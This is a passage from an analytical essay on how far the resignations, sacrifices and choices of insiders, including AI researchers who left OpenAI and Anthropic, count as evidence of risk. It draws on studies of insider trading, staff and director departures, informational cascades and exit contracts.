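The 2011 Fukushima accident came closer to what Bridenbaugh had warned about. Three reactors with Mark I containments melted down after an earthquake and tsunami cut off their power, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped. Yet Bridenbaugh told ABC News he believed General Electric's later modifications had dealt with the flaw that led him to resign, though he still thought the Mark I was somewhat more likely than other designs to fail in an accident. He had correctly identified the containment as the weak part of the plant but had not foreseen how it would fail.

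The engineers' public forecast was also more likely to come true than it sounded. Even at the official rate, 400 reactors would have one core melt about every 50 years, so an accident somewhere was close to certain in the long run. The dispute was about how often such accidents would occur. No accident could settle whether the plants should close, because that also depends on the harm done by coal and other alternatives, and reactor engineers have no special authority on that question.

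The expertise of David Parnas, a computer scientist, matched his claim more closely. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, and gave up a fee of $1,000 a day. He had long advised the US Navy on software and did not oppose defence work. He argued that nobody could ever trust the system's software because its designers would have to guess what weapons and decoys the enemy would use, could not test it realistically before the first attack, and would have no time to correct errors during the battle.

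These arguments were well within Parnas's expertise, and he published them in a series of short essays, so other computer scientists could assess them without considering what he had given up. Other members of the panel disagreed, concluding in their report that the software was feasible if the designers made the system decentralized enough. His claim was never tested, because the United States never built the system and later defences were designed to stop small numbers of missiles rather than thousands of warheads at once.

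### Two forecasts that failed

Ed Yourdon, a well-known author on software engineering, warned in the late 1990s that computers would fail in 2000 because many programs stored the year as two digits. He wrote *Time Bomb 2000* with his daughter Jennifer, moved from New York to New Mexico, and forecast a year of disruption followed by a decade of economic depression. The faults that occurred on 1 January 2000 were scattered and mostly minor.

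Programmers who had worked for years to fix the code deserve some of the credit, and warnings like Yourdon's encouraged that work. But countries that had spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. Yourdon knew that large software projects usually finish late, so he had good reason to expect that some repairs would miss the deadline. To predict a depression, he also had to judge how banks, power companies and governments would cope with faulty computers, and he had no comparable experience of that.

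Guy McPherson made a larger and more lasting sacrifice than Coxon. In 2009 the ecologist left a tenured professorship at the University of Arizona and moved to an off-grid homestead in New Mexico. He had predicted in 2007 that oil shortages would cause permanent blackouts in cities from 2012. He later forecast that climate change would wipe out humanity, and in 2018 he predicted that no humans would be left on Earth by 2026, but more than eight billion people were alive when that year began.

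McPherson was a scientist but not a climate physicist, so he would have ranked below climate researchers on Anderson's scale. Several of those researchers had publicly rejected his reading of their work. He also left the university years before he gave 2026 as the date. His sacrifice was evidence that he expected industrial society to collapse, and an outsider would have been wrong to count it in favour of the later forecast.

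### How pay and sacrifice affect belief

Experts' circumstances can influence what they sincerely believe. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have tested more promising drugs or withheld bad results, so distorted judgement may not explain the whole gap. But Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, reviews evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

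When employees become alarmed despite being paid to stay calm, their alarm suggests unusually good evidence only if strong evidence overcomes the financial pressure more often than weak evidence does. If pay halves both figures in the earlier example, from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.15, the ratio is still 2. If pay mainly suppresses doubts that rest on weak evidence, and the figures become 0.4 and 0.1, the ratio rises to 4, and an employee's worry is stronger evidence of risk than the worry of an expert with no money at stake.

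Employees of AI companies hold shares that are worth more if AI becomes very powerful, so they have a financial reason to expect rapid progress, as well as a reason to think their own employer is careful. Their pay therefore doesn't clearly make them calmer about risk. Lambert describes a social influence too, saying his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree that people at the laboratories have a "religious energy". He thinks life there distorts anyone's sense of technical progress. This is one observer's impression, but if he is right, resigning removes a researcher's financial interest and leaves the beliefs formed while working there.

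A sacrifice may strengthen a belief, because someone who has given up a career for a cause would find it painful to conclude that the cause was mistaken. The best-known evidence for this comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, according to the book, the committed believers kept their faith and began seeking converts with new energy. One of them, the physician Charles Laughead, had lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings and told Riecken, "I can't afford to doubt."

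*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened archives to show that much of this account is false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin soon told a magazine that she had not really expected a physical rescue, and the group broke up. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken had joined the group under false pretences, and its members regarded him as a spiritual authority. That night he told Laughead that his faith was failing and asked for help, and Laughead gave his speech in reply. Martin wrote her message explaining why the flood had been called off only after Riecken returned and announced that his doubts were gone. Kelly adds that later studies of other groups generally found that failed predictions weakened conviction or recruitment.

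The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly gives too little weight to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened afterwards. Kelly agrees that all three went on believing in contact with aliens, and he found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. So they seem to have dropped the prediction but kept the outlook behind it. McPherson did something similar when he moved from predicting blackouts to predicting extinction. An outsider who expects a failed prediction to change such a person's mind may find that the person only sets a new date.

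Gulyas also doubts that the book's flaws do much damage to cognitive dissonance, the wider theory that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done. But Vaidis and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on the theory when they coordinated 39 laboratories to repeat one of its classic experiments, in which students write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that students' opinions will shift more if they feel free to refuse, but feeling free made no reliable difference. Sacrifice may still harden belief, but the evidence is weaker than the theory's place in textbooks suggests.

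Any hardening of belief would mostly affect what experts say after they have made a sacrifice. The belief that led Kokotajlo to resign from OpenAI came before his sacrifice, so the sacrifice can't explain it. His later warnings are more open to suspicion, as is Bengio's persistence in his new field, which might partly reflect the difficulty of admitting that the change was a mistake. Outsiders can compare what such people wrote before and after, and look for revisions they would have been reluctant to make. In 2025, for instance, Kokotajlo publicly moved his forecast for the arrival of advanced AI to a later date, although his best-known work had drawn attention to 2027.

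## Whether insiders' personal choices have predicted outcomes

Single cases like Marshall's and McPherson's can't show how often sincere experts are right. Measuring that requires records of many insiders' choices, including unannounced ones, and of what happened afterwards. Economists have collected such records mainly in business and finance, where public documents show who bought, sold or left, and it soon becomes clear who was right.

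### Mortgage managers and their own homes

House prices in twenty large American urban areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30% by the end of 2011. Banks had contributed to the boom by bundling mortgages and selling investors claims on the repayments, a practice called securitization. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known a crash was coming. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

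Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this suspicion by examining what the bankers did with their own houses. A manager might sell bad mortgages to earn a bonus, whatever they believed, but would still want to protect their own money. The economists used the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in early 2006, to trace 400 midlevel managers who worked with mortgage securities. They then used deeds and tax records to find which homes each manager had owned between 2000 and 2010.

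The economists compared the managers with two groups of 400 people who had no inside knowledge of housing. One group was equity analysts who worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but covered companies other than homebuilders. The other was lawyers outside real estate, whom the economists matched to the managers by age and place of work.

Managers who foresaw the crash would have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. People often buy a first home because of their stage of life, so the economists focused on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes. In 2005, near the peak, the managers sold less and bought more than either comparison group.

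| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Mortgage managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the economists estimated that managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than analysts did, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between managers and lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. In Southern California, where prices rose and fell more steeply than in New York, the gap between managers and analysts was even larger, but that comparison involved only 52 people.

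All three groups would have done better over the decade if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000. The managers' trading cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did. Managers who issued mortgage securities also did worse than managers who invested in them, which would be surprising if the issuers had known best how bad the securities were.

Bonuses might explain some of the purchases, since the incomes of managers who bought homes were about $92,000 higher during the boom than before it. But a manager who expected a crash should also have expected the bonuses to stop. Compared with the other groups, the managers did not buy noticeably cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and in 2007 and 2008 they sold recently bought homes much more often.

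Cheng and colleagues could not see whether some managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing shares. The purchases also don't show what the managers thought of subprime loans, which went to riskier borrowers than themselves. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people in the business called mortgage securities garbage, but a trader could think that of a particular bundle of loans and still expect national house prices to keep rising.

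The sample came from a 2006 conference, so it did not include anyone who had already left the business in alarm. The study therefore shows that the insiders who stayed did not foresee the crash, but not whether those who had left foresaw it.

The managers' home purchases suggest that their confidence was sincere, because they staked their own money on the market their work depended on and had little reason to stage a house purchase for investors. But they were wrong about the largest risk in their own industry. An outsider who learned of the purchases in 2005 and felt reassured would have been misled about the danger, even though the managers' confidence was real. Outsiders who suspect experts of hiding a risk should also consider that the experts may be unaware of it.

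### Share trades by company insiders

Insiders have done better at predicting how their own companies will perform. American law requires a company's senior officers, its directors and anyone who owns more than 10% of its shares to report their trades in its stock. Outsiders can learn nothing about the company from many of these trades, because insiders also sell shares to pay bills or diversify their savings, and buy them when a bonus arrives.

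In *Decoding Inside Information*, Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012) used a simple rule to set aside insiders' routine trades. They looked at insiders who had traded in each of the previous three years, and classed those who had traded in the same calendar month every year as routine and the rest as opportunistic. Routine traders made 55% of the later trades in the sample, which ran from 1986 to 2007.

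The economists illustrate the difference with two directors of one large company, whom they call Smith and Johnson. Smith traded every April, and in the month after his April 1997 sale the shares rose 3.2%. Johnson traded in no regular pattern. After he sold that December, the shares fell 12.6% as the company reported losing customers and a state government opened an investigation.

Across the whole sample, an investor who bought what opportunistic insiders bought and bet against what they sold would have earned 0.82% a month more than standard measures of risk explain. That figure weights larger companies more heavily, and with equal weights it was 1.8%. With the same two weightings, copying routine insiders would have earned −0.20% and 0.43%, neither clearly different from zero. The evidence is more disputed for sales than for purchases, and later researchers have questioned whether even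 opportunistic sales predict falling prices.

Opportunistic trades also predicted company news, such as earnings announcements, which suggests that these insiders were acting on facts. The best-informed insiders ranked below chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs, lived near the company, and had usually been connected with it for longer than average. An outsider who gives most weight to the most eminent person's choices may therefore overlook people who are better informed.

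Resignations can be routine in the same sense. If employees commonly leave just after a bonus or a vesting date, a departure at that time is weak evidence about danger, whatever the employee writes in a farewell message. Coxon's early departure does not fit that pattern.

Even an informative choice may change the odds very little. Suppose a company's shares typically beat or trail the market by about 10 percentage points in a month, and an insider's opportunistic purchase raises the expected return by 0.9 points, roughly the effect Cohen and colleagues found. The chance that the shares beat the market rises from 50% to about 54%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Investors can profit from such weak evidence by combining thousands of trades, which an outsider judging a single resignation cannot do.

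### Employees and directors who leave

In *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020) used the LinkedIn profiles of just over a million people to count how many joined and left about a thousand large American companies each month between 1985 and 2016. They ranked the companies by net departures (leavers minus joiners, as a share of staff).

Shares in the 25% of companies with the fewest net departures later outperformed shares in the 25% with the most by about 0.4% a month, or 5% a year, after the usual adjustments for risk. Shares in the companies losing the most staff still rose by about 1.5% in an average month, against 1.8% for the other group, so a high rate of departures was a sign of somewhat lower returns rather than collapse.

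Departures predicted returns better than arrivals did, as one would expect if people learn most about a company by working there. The movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers were informative, while those of finance staff, office administrators and consultants were not. Net departures also tended to precede a rise in costs but not a change in revenue. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that engineers, for instance, see production setbacks before investors do.

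LinkedIn profiles don't show whether people left by choice, so executives who knew of trouble might have caused the pattern by firing people. The economists argue against this explanation because executives' own share trades were not consistent with it. They also surveyed people in the sample, and the 169 leavers who answered rated their employer's prospects at 4.39 out of 5 as a reason for leaving, compared with 3.62 for personal circumstances. However, only about 16% of those contacted for the wider survey replied, and people may prefer to remember their decision as shrewd.

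When an ordinary company's prospects are failing, its employees mostly react in the same way, by looking for a better job. The number who leave can therefore be informative even if nobody explains why they left. In the earlier example, the refusers and disaster-preventers reacted to danger in opposite ways, so their choices cancelled out.

Departures of company directors provide similar evidence. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) studied directors who were not also managers of the company. Most of their departures were predictable from facts such as age, poor attendance or a new seat on another board. The economists called a departure a surprise if the director was under 70 or, under two stricter definitions, if a statistical model had estimated a more than 75% chance that the director would stay another year.

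After surprise departures, companies had worse profits and share returns. Over the next twelve months they were more likely to correct their published accounts, face a lawsuit for securities fraud or make an acquisition that investors disliked. The economists found no such increase after expected departures.

This pattern might have arisen because the directors saw trouble coming and left, or because losing good directors got the companies into trouble. To separate the two explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who died, since they had not chosen to leave. Performance did not measurably worsen after these deaths, so they concluded that the other directors had probably left because they expected bad news. Deaths in office are rare, however, so this test could miss a moderate effect of losing a director.

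When safety researchers leave an AI company, outsiders should consider both that the researchers may know of a problem and that the company may become less safe without them. In the second case, the departure raises the risk but doesn't reveal any hidden fact.

Directors have a personal reason to leave early, because a scandal can cost them seats on other boards. *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (Business Ethics, 2010) explains that an executive who sits on the board has more reason to stay and fix the problem, since resigning would probably mean giving up a job as well. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite research finding that directors generally do not give the true reason for leaving. A bland resignation statement is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

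### What doctors choose for themselves

Patients sometimes ask a doctor, "What would you do?", hoping for a more honest answer than official advice. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) tested whether doctors' own choices differ from their advice. They gave American primary care doctors a choice between two treatments for a dangerous illness, one of which offered a better chance of survival but a risk of unpleasant side effects. They randomly assigned the doctors either to choose as if they were the patient or to advise a patient.

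In a colon cancer scenario with 242 doctors, 37.8% chose the treatment with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 24.5% recommended it, according to figures that the blog Healthcare Economist quotes from the paper. In a bird flu scenario with 698 doctors, the shares were 62.9% and 48.5%.

Doctors given the same scenario had the same facts whether they were choosing or advising, so private information can't explain these gaps. They must have weighed the facts differently when they imagined being ill. Ubel told American Medical News (2011) that he sometimes expects doctors' recommendations to be more dispassionate than their own choices, and therefore better. The doctors were answering a survey, so the results show only what they thought they would do.

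Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, examined how closely patients in Sweden actually followed 63 medication guidelines. Patients with no doctor in the family complied 54.4% of the time, and doctors and their close relatives complied 3.8 percentage points less often than similar patients. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't suit a particular case, or they may feel freer to ignore advice. Lower compliance alone can't show which, so a patient who copied a doctor's habits might be copying either knowledge or carelessness.

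### When an act reveals a fact

Employees who report misconduct inside their company also take a personal risk, but they make a claim that somebody can investigate. NAVEX, a firm that runs reporting hotlines for employers, has found in recent years that investigators substantiate a little over 40% of reports. Most reports concern everyday matters such as treatment at work. Employers often investigate themselves, and an unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false.

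A report can be strong evidence even if fewer than half of such reports succeed. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has committed a particular breach, and an employee's report raises this to 40%. The odds have moved from 1:19 to 2:3, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 13. In the earlier example of experts' general worry, the ratio was at most 2.

An insider's report of a breach can be much stronger evidence than a warning based on published arguments, because the breach may have caused the report. An engineer who saw a colleague falsify a test would probably not have complained if the test had been honest, but an expert could easily reach an alarming conclusion from published arguments even if the risk were low. Private information therefore matters more than the size of the sacrifice. A resignation can reveal a fact only if the person had access to it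 and would have been less likely to resign if it were not true.

### The conditions for prediction

In all the studies where insiders' choices predicted outcomes well, the insiders had private information about a specific organization, the outcome affected them personally, and the outcome was known soon afterward.

| Choice | Private information about the outcome | Personal stake | When the answer came | Did the choices predict it? |
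|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage managers' home purchases | Little about national house prices | Large | After one to several years | No |
| Opportunistic share trades | Yes | Money | Within about six months | Yes, on average |
| Employees' departures | Yes | Job and future pay | Within about three months | Yes, slightly |
| Surprise departures of directors | Yes | Reputation | Within about a year | Yes, on average |
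| Doctors' choices in a survey | None beyond the scenario | Imagined | Never | Not tested |

The mortgage managers had a large personal stake in the outcome and still got it wrong, so a stake is not enough to make a judgment accurate. It gives people a reason to think carefully, but it doesn't give them facts that nobody in the industry has. The managers knew a great deal about mortgages, but the crash depended on whether house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and working on a trading desk gave them no special insight into that.

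People who get frequent, quick feedback on their predictions can improve their judgement, and outsiders can find out whose judgement to trust. But some of the insiders needed little forecasting skill, because the company's problems had already begun and only had to become public. These studies can't separate the value of private information from the value of quick feedback, because the successful insiders usually had both. Studies in which insiders' choices predict something may also be easier to publish than studies in which they predict nothing.

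### Present failures and extinction

An AI researcher may be well placed to judge whether their own company has a safety problem now. If the company had skipped a test it promised to run, or guarded its models poorly, staff close to the work would know before outsiders did, and an incident or an audit might confirm it within months. Like directors, these staff could lose standing if a scandal broke while they were still there, but if they own shares they could lose money by exposing the problem.

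Insiders who are worried about risk may prefer to leave quietly, so an unusual number of unexplained departures from a safety team could be evidence of risk even if nobody issued a warning. Outsiders would have to compare the number with normal turnover in a field where rivals recruit aggressively, and exclude people who left just after their shares vested.

The same researcher is much less well placed to judge the risk of extinction. They may see new models some months before the public, but no company has records that show whether AI will kill everyone. Leaving doesn't protect them from the outcome, so they lack the directors' incentive to get out in time. They also have no earlier cases to learn from, because nobody would have survived one.

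A researcher forecasting extinction is more like the mortgage managers than the directors, because both the researcher and the managers have to judge an event that would affect the whole world or a whole country, with few or no precedents, from inside an industry where people share many assumptions. The managers were collectively overconfident, so the comparison doesn't support outsiders who feel reassured because most AI researchers stay in their jobs. It also doesn't show that those who leave in fear of extinction are usually right.

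Outsiders can therefore sometimes learn less about a company from someone who gave up a lot to leave than from someone who gave up little. Leike gave up little, but he complained about how OpenAI treated safety, which he had seen for himself. Coxon, who gave up more, was mainly making a forecast. Leike's complaint is closer to the kind of judgement that insiders have made well, though an outsider would still want to know whether other staff saw the same thing.

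Evidence of a present failure can also change an outsider's view of extinction risk, but only to the extent that the two are connected. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has skipped important tests. The outsider would put the probability that extinction risk is high at 8% if the company had skipped them and 4% if it had not, so the overall probability is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 4%, or 4.8%. If a well-placed researcher's resignation raises the chance of skipped tests to 50%, a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability that extinction risk is high rises to 6%. The resignation gives the outsider good reason to demand an audit of the company but only a little evidence about extinction risk.

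## Who leaves, who speaks and who is heard

Outsiders have no complete record of AI researchers' choices like the one economists had of insiders' share trades. They hear about researchers who entered the field, left a job because of a danger, felt free to say so and caught a reporter's attention. Others go unheard at each stage, partly because of how worried they are.

### Who enters

Building advanced AI appeals mainly to people who think it is possible. Many insiders at the leading laboratories were among the first to bet on AI's progress, as Lambert (2026) points out in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 computer scientists, 1,000 expect superintelligent AI soon, and 500 of those 1,000 fear it. If 30% of the 1,000 join AI companies and 2% of the other 9,000 do, the companies employ 480 people, 150 of whom are afraid. Fear is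 about six times as common inside the companies (31%) as in the whole field (5%), even though nobody has learned anything by working there.

Who chooses to join AI companies can also make insiders look less worried about risk than the field as a whole. Someone who thinks the work is unforgivable never applies, while someone who hopes to make AI safer may apply because of the danger. People who expect powerful AI are therefore almost certainly overrepresented at these companies. Whether people who fear it are overrepresented too depends on whether the danger attracts more people than it repels.

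This objection applies less to people who change their minds after joining. Coxon had read Bostrom's book at school, so some of his worry predated his joining. But he told Hindustan Times that he had assumed governments would coordinate to slow development if necessary, and that AI models then improved at mathematics much faster than he expected. His surprise is better evidence than his earlier worry, though outsiders could follow the progress in mathematics themselves.

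### The most worried of a thousand

In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, where their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the case to illustrate a general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of the common good, harmful steps happen too often, because only one person needs to overestimate the benefits.

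In their model, a step has a true value V, and each of N people estimates V with an independent random error. If V is negative, the probability that at least one person wrongly thinks the step worthwhile is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one of them makes it is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of the estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, but the highest estimate drifts further above it.

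Any one of thousands of researchers can issue a public warning, and the most worried are the most likely to do so. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 1%, and researchers estimate it with independent errors whose standard deviation is one unit in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). An error of one unit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. The typical researcher's estimate is 1%, but the most worried researcher's estimate depends on how many researchers there are.

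| Number of researchers | Typical estimate of the most worried |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 32% |

A risk of 1% is −4.60 in log-odds. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.24. Adding that to −4.60 gives −1.36, or a probability of about 20%.

An outsider who knew the size of the group and of its members' errors could subtract the 3.24. If the most worried of 1,000 people put the risk at 70%, as Kokotajlo did, the corrected figure would be about 8%. But if the standard deviation of the errors were two units instead of one, it would be about 0.4%. The correction depends heavily on how much honest experts' estimates vary. It also fails if the experts share a mistaken assumption, because then even the typical estimate is wrong.

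The calmest of the 1,000 researchers would estimate a 1% risk at about 0.04%, and some situations select for calm people. If several companies can build a dangerous system, and each goes ahead only when its leaders think the danger is acceptable, the companies with the least worried leaders will go first. Outsiders should therefore discount reassurance from people at the leading companies as well as alarm from people who quit.

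Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such situations hold back from acting alone. In one version of their model, a person should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 when two people could act, or more than 1 when four could. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that their 2016 paper concedes history doesn't clearly support this advice. The case for holding back is especially weak for warnings, because the public can ignore a mistaken warning, whereas nobody could undo the release of the rabbits. Outsiders would also know less about how many experts were worried if those experts kept quiet out of modesty.

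### Counting the people who stay

Counting everyone who faced the same choice is a better remedy than discounting the loudest voice. Suppose that 3% of researchers leave in protest in a given year if R is true and 1% if it is false. One departure then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ignoring the researchers who stayed, twelve independent departures have a ratio of 3^12, or 531,441, which would raise an outsider's probability for R from 5% to over 99.99%.

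If those twelve people came from a staff of 1,000, however, another 988 stayed. Staying is slightly less probable if R is true (97% against 99%), so each person who stays contributes a ratio of 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. One such factor barely matters, but 988 of them do:

3^12 × (0.97/0.99)^988 ≈ 0.001

The 12 departures are now evidence against R, by about 1,000 to 1. An outsider should expect 30 departures if R is true and 10 if it is false, and 12 is much closer to 10. Only 19 or more departures would favour R.

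This result is fragile because nobody knows the two rates. In the second row below, both rates are lower, but departure is still three times as likely if R is true.

| Leave if R is true | Leave if R is false | Likelihood ratio of 12 leavers and 988 stayers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 0.001 |
| 1.2% | 0.4% | About 180 |
| Outsider thinks either pair of rates equally likely | | 1.2 |

An outsider who can't choose between the two pairs of rates raises their estimate only from 5% to 6%. If fear of a disaster leads as many researchers to join or stay to prevent it as to leave, the rates may not differ at all, and then neither leaving nor staying is evidence about the risk.

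The outsider also has to decide whom to count. At the original rates, five departures give a ratio of about 150 in favour of R if they come from a safety team of 30, but less than one in a million if they come from a company of 1,000. The safety team may be the better group to watch, since its members know more about the danger. But an outsider who chooses it only after hearing that five of its members have left is choosing the group in which the departures look most alarming.

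### Turnover at AI companies

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, found that 80% of Anthropic's hires stayed at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, OpenAI lost about 18% of its hires a year and Anthropic about 11%. The firm's next report, SignalFire (2026), put attrition among engineers at about 9% for twelve large technology companies combined, but gave no turnover figures for individual AI companies.

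Neither report gives people's reasons for leaving, and total turnover is too noisy to reveal them. A company of 1,000 that loses 18% of its staff in a year loses about 180 people, and chance makes that number vary by about 12 in either direction. A rise in protest departures from 10 to 30 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Recruitment by rivals makes it even harder. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made personal offers to leading researchers at other companies during a hiring drive in summer 2025.

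Where people go is a little more informative. Fortune (2025), using the same SignalFire data, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic's reputation for caution may explain some of this, but so may its rapid growth and the prospect of valuable shares, and engineers who move there are still building advanced AI.

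Outsiders can't reliably count departures over safety for the calculation unless they know why each person left. Lists compiled from public statements don't provide a reliable count either, because they leave out anyone who said nothing and, like thezvi's list for OpenAI, may include people the company fired.

### The staff who remain

When worried people leave a company, the remaining staff look calmer as a group even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 employees are worried, and that 20% of the worried leave each year along with 5% of the others. After three years about 154 worried employees and 600 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 30% to 20%. An outsider who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the staff had learned from experience to worry less. A company could also produce this effect by making life unpleasant for its critics.

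People who leave one company may also make the company they join look more alarmed. Leike brought his concerns with him when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so a difference in outlook between the two companies could partly reflect where worried researchers prefer to work rather than what either group has seen.

Samuel Marks has said that concern at Anthropic generally rises with seniority, which does not fit this pattern. If worried people left faster and nothing else were happening, the longest-serving employees would be the least worried. Senior staff may become more worried as they learn more, or Anthropic's early recruits may have been unusually worried when they arrived. Their concern would be evidence of something they learned at work only if the first explanation were right.

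The same process limits what outsiders can learn from counting the stayers again each year. People who have decided that the danger doesn't justify leaving will mostly stay the next year too, so their second decision adds little evidence to the first.

### People who influence one another

The figures of 531,441 and 0.001 both depend on each person having decided alone. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out what happens when people watch one another. In their basic model, people choose in turn whether to adopt a course of action. Each has a private hint about whether it is worthwhile and sees what earlier people chose, but not their hints.

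The first person follows their own hint. The second does the same if their hint agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two make the same choice, the third should copy them whatever the third hint suggests, because the two choices together outweigh it. Everyone after that is in the same position. The economists call this an informational cascade. Once it starts, people's choices reveal nothing about their private hints.

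If each hint is right 70% of the time, the group ends up in the right cascade about 75% of the time and the wrong one about 25%. A hundred people who agree because of a cascade are therefore only slightly more reliable than one person acting alone. Twelve independent hints that all pointed the same way would have a likelihood ratio of about 26,000, while a cascade has a ratio of about 3, however many people join it. Even when hints are barely better than guesses, there is a more than 99.9% chance that a cascade starts within the first ten people.

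In an AI company, a cascade of staying seems more likely than a cascade of leaving. An employee with private doubts sees hundreds of colleagues stay and may conclude that the doubts are mistaken, while some of those colleagues are reasoning the same way. The 988 people who stayed would then represent far fewer than 988 separate judgements, and the ratio of 0.001 would greatly overstate the evidence against R.

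Bikhchandani and colleagues also argue that cascades rest on so little information that a small public event can reverse them. If many researchers spoke out after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, they might be revealing doubts they had held for years, or they might all be reacting to the incident itself, which outsiders would also have read about.

Shared backgrounds make departures less independent even when nobody copies anyone. Hindustan Times reports that three of the six members of Coxon's International Mathematical Olympiad team went on to work for AI laboratories. One of his teammates, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, and later wrote of the AI race that "we may not survive this". As a young man in London, Coxon also belonged to a community of "rationalists", who prize rigorous reasoning, and lived in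 a house where some future AI researchers came to parties.

Coxon noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team left, including Kokotajlo, but he waited more than two years before leaving the industry himself, so he wasn't simply copying them. Still, an outsider shouldn't assume that he, Benton and Kokotajlo reached the same conclusion independently.

In the earlier example, experts become worried with probability 0.6 if R is true and 0.3 if it is false, so one worried expert has a ratio of 2 and two independent ones have a ratio of 4. Suppose instead that the second expert adopts the first one's view 80% of the time and decides independently the other 20%. Once the first is worried, the second is worried with probability 0.92 if R is true and 0.86 if it is false. The second expert's worry then has a ratio of only about 1.07, which brings the pair's combined ratio to about 2.1.

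Coordinated publicity can make warnings look more independent than they are. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the day Coxon announced his resignation. Lambert thinks the publicity was opportunistic coordination rather than a political campaign, since nobody involved seems to have known how far the story would spread. Either way, the coordination increased the audience for the warnings without increasing the number of people who had examined the danger.

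### Who may speak

The exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign barred departing OpenAI employees who signed it from ever disparaging the company but not from praising it, which biased what outsiders heard in OpenAI's favor. A colleague who was just as worried as Kokotajlo but signed would have looked to outsiders like someone with no complaint.

Contracts that deter leavers from speaking can greatly change what outsiders should infer from silence. Suppose that half of worried leavers and 2% of unworried ones would issue a public warning if they were free to. Silence is then about half as probable from a worried leaver as from an unworried one, so it is mildly reassuring. If a contract deters nine in ten of those who would have spoken, 95% of worried leavers and 99.8% of unworried ones stay silent. Silence is then 0.95 times as probable from a worried leaver as from an unworried one,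 so it offers almost no reassurance.

Once OpenAI dropped the clause, former employees could criticize the company more freely. Outsiders who compare the number of public warnings before and after May 2024 may therefore mistake a change in contracts for a change in how worried people were.

Shares can discourage criticism even without such a clause. An employee whose next large grant vests in six months has a reason to stay quiet until then, and when they do leave, it will look routine. Former employees who can't yet sell their shares, like Ho, have a reason not to damage the company's value. These incentives mostly lead people to hide their concerns or voice them later, so probably more people at AI companies are worried than have said so publicly.

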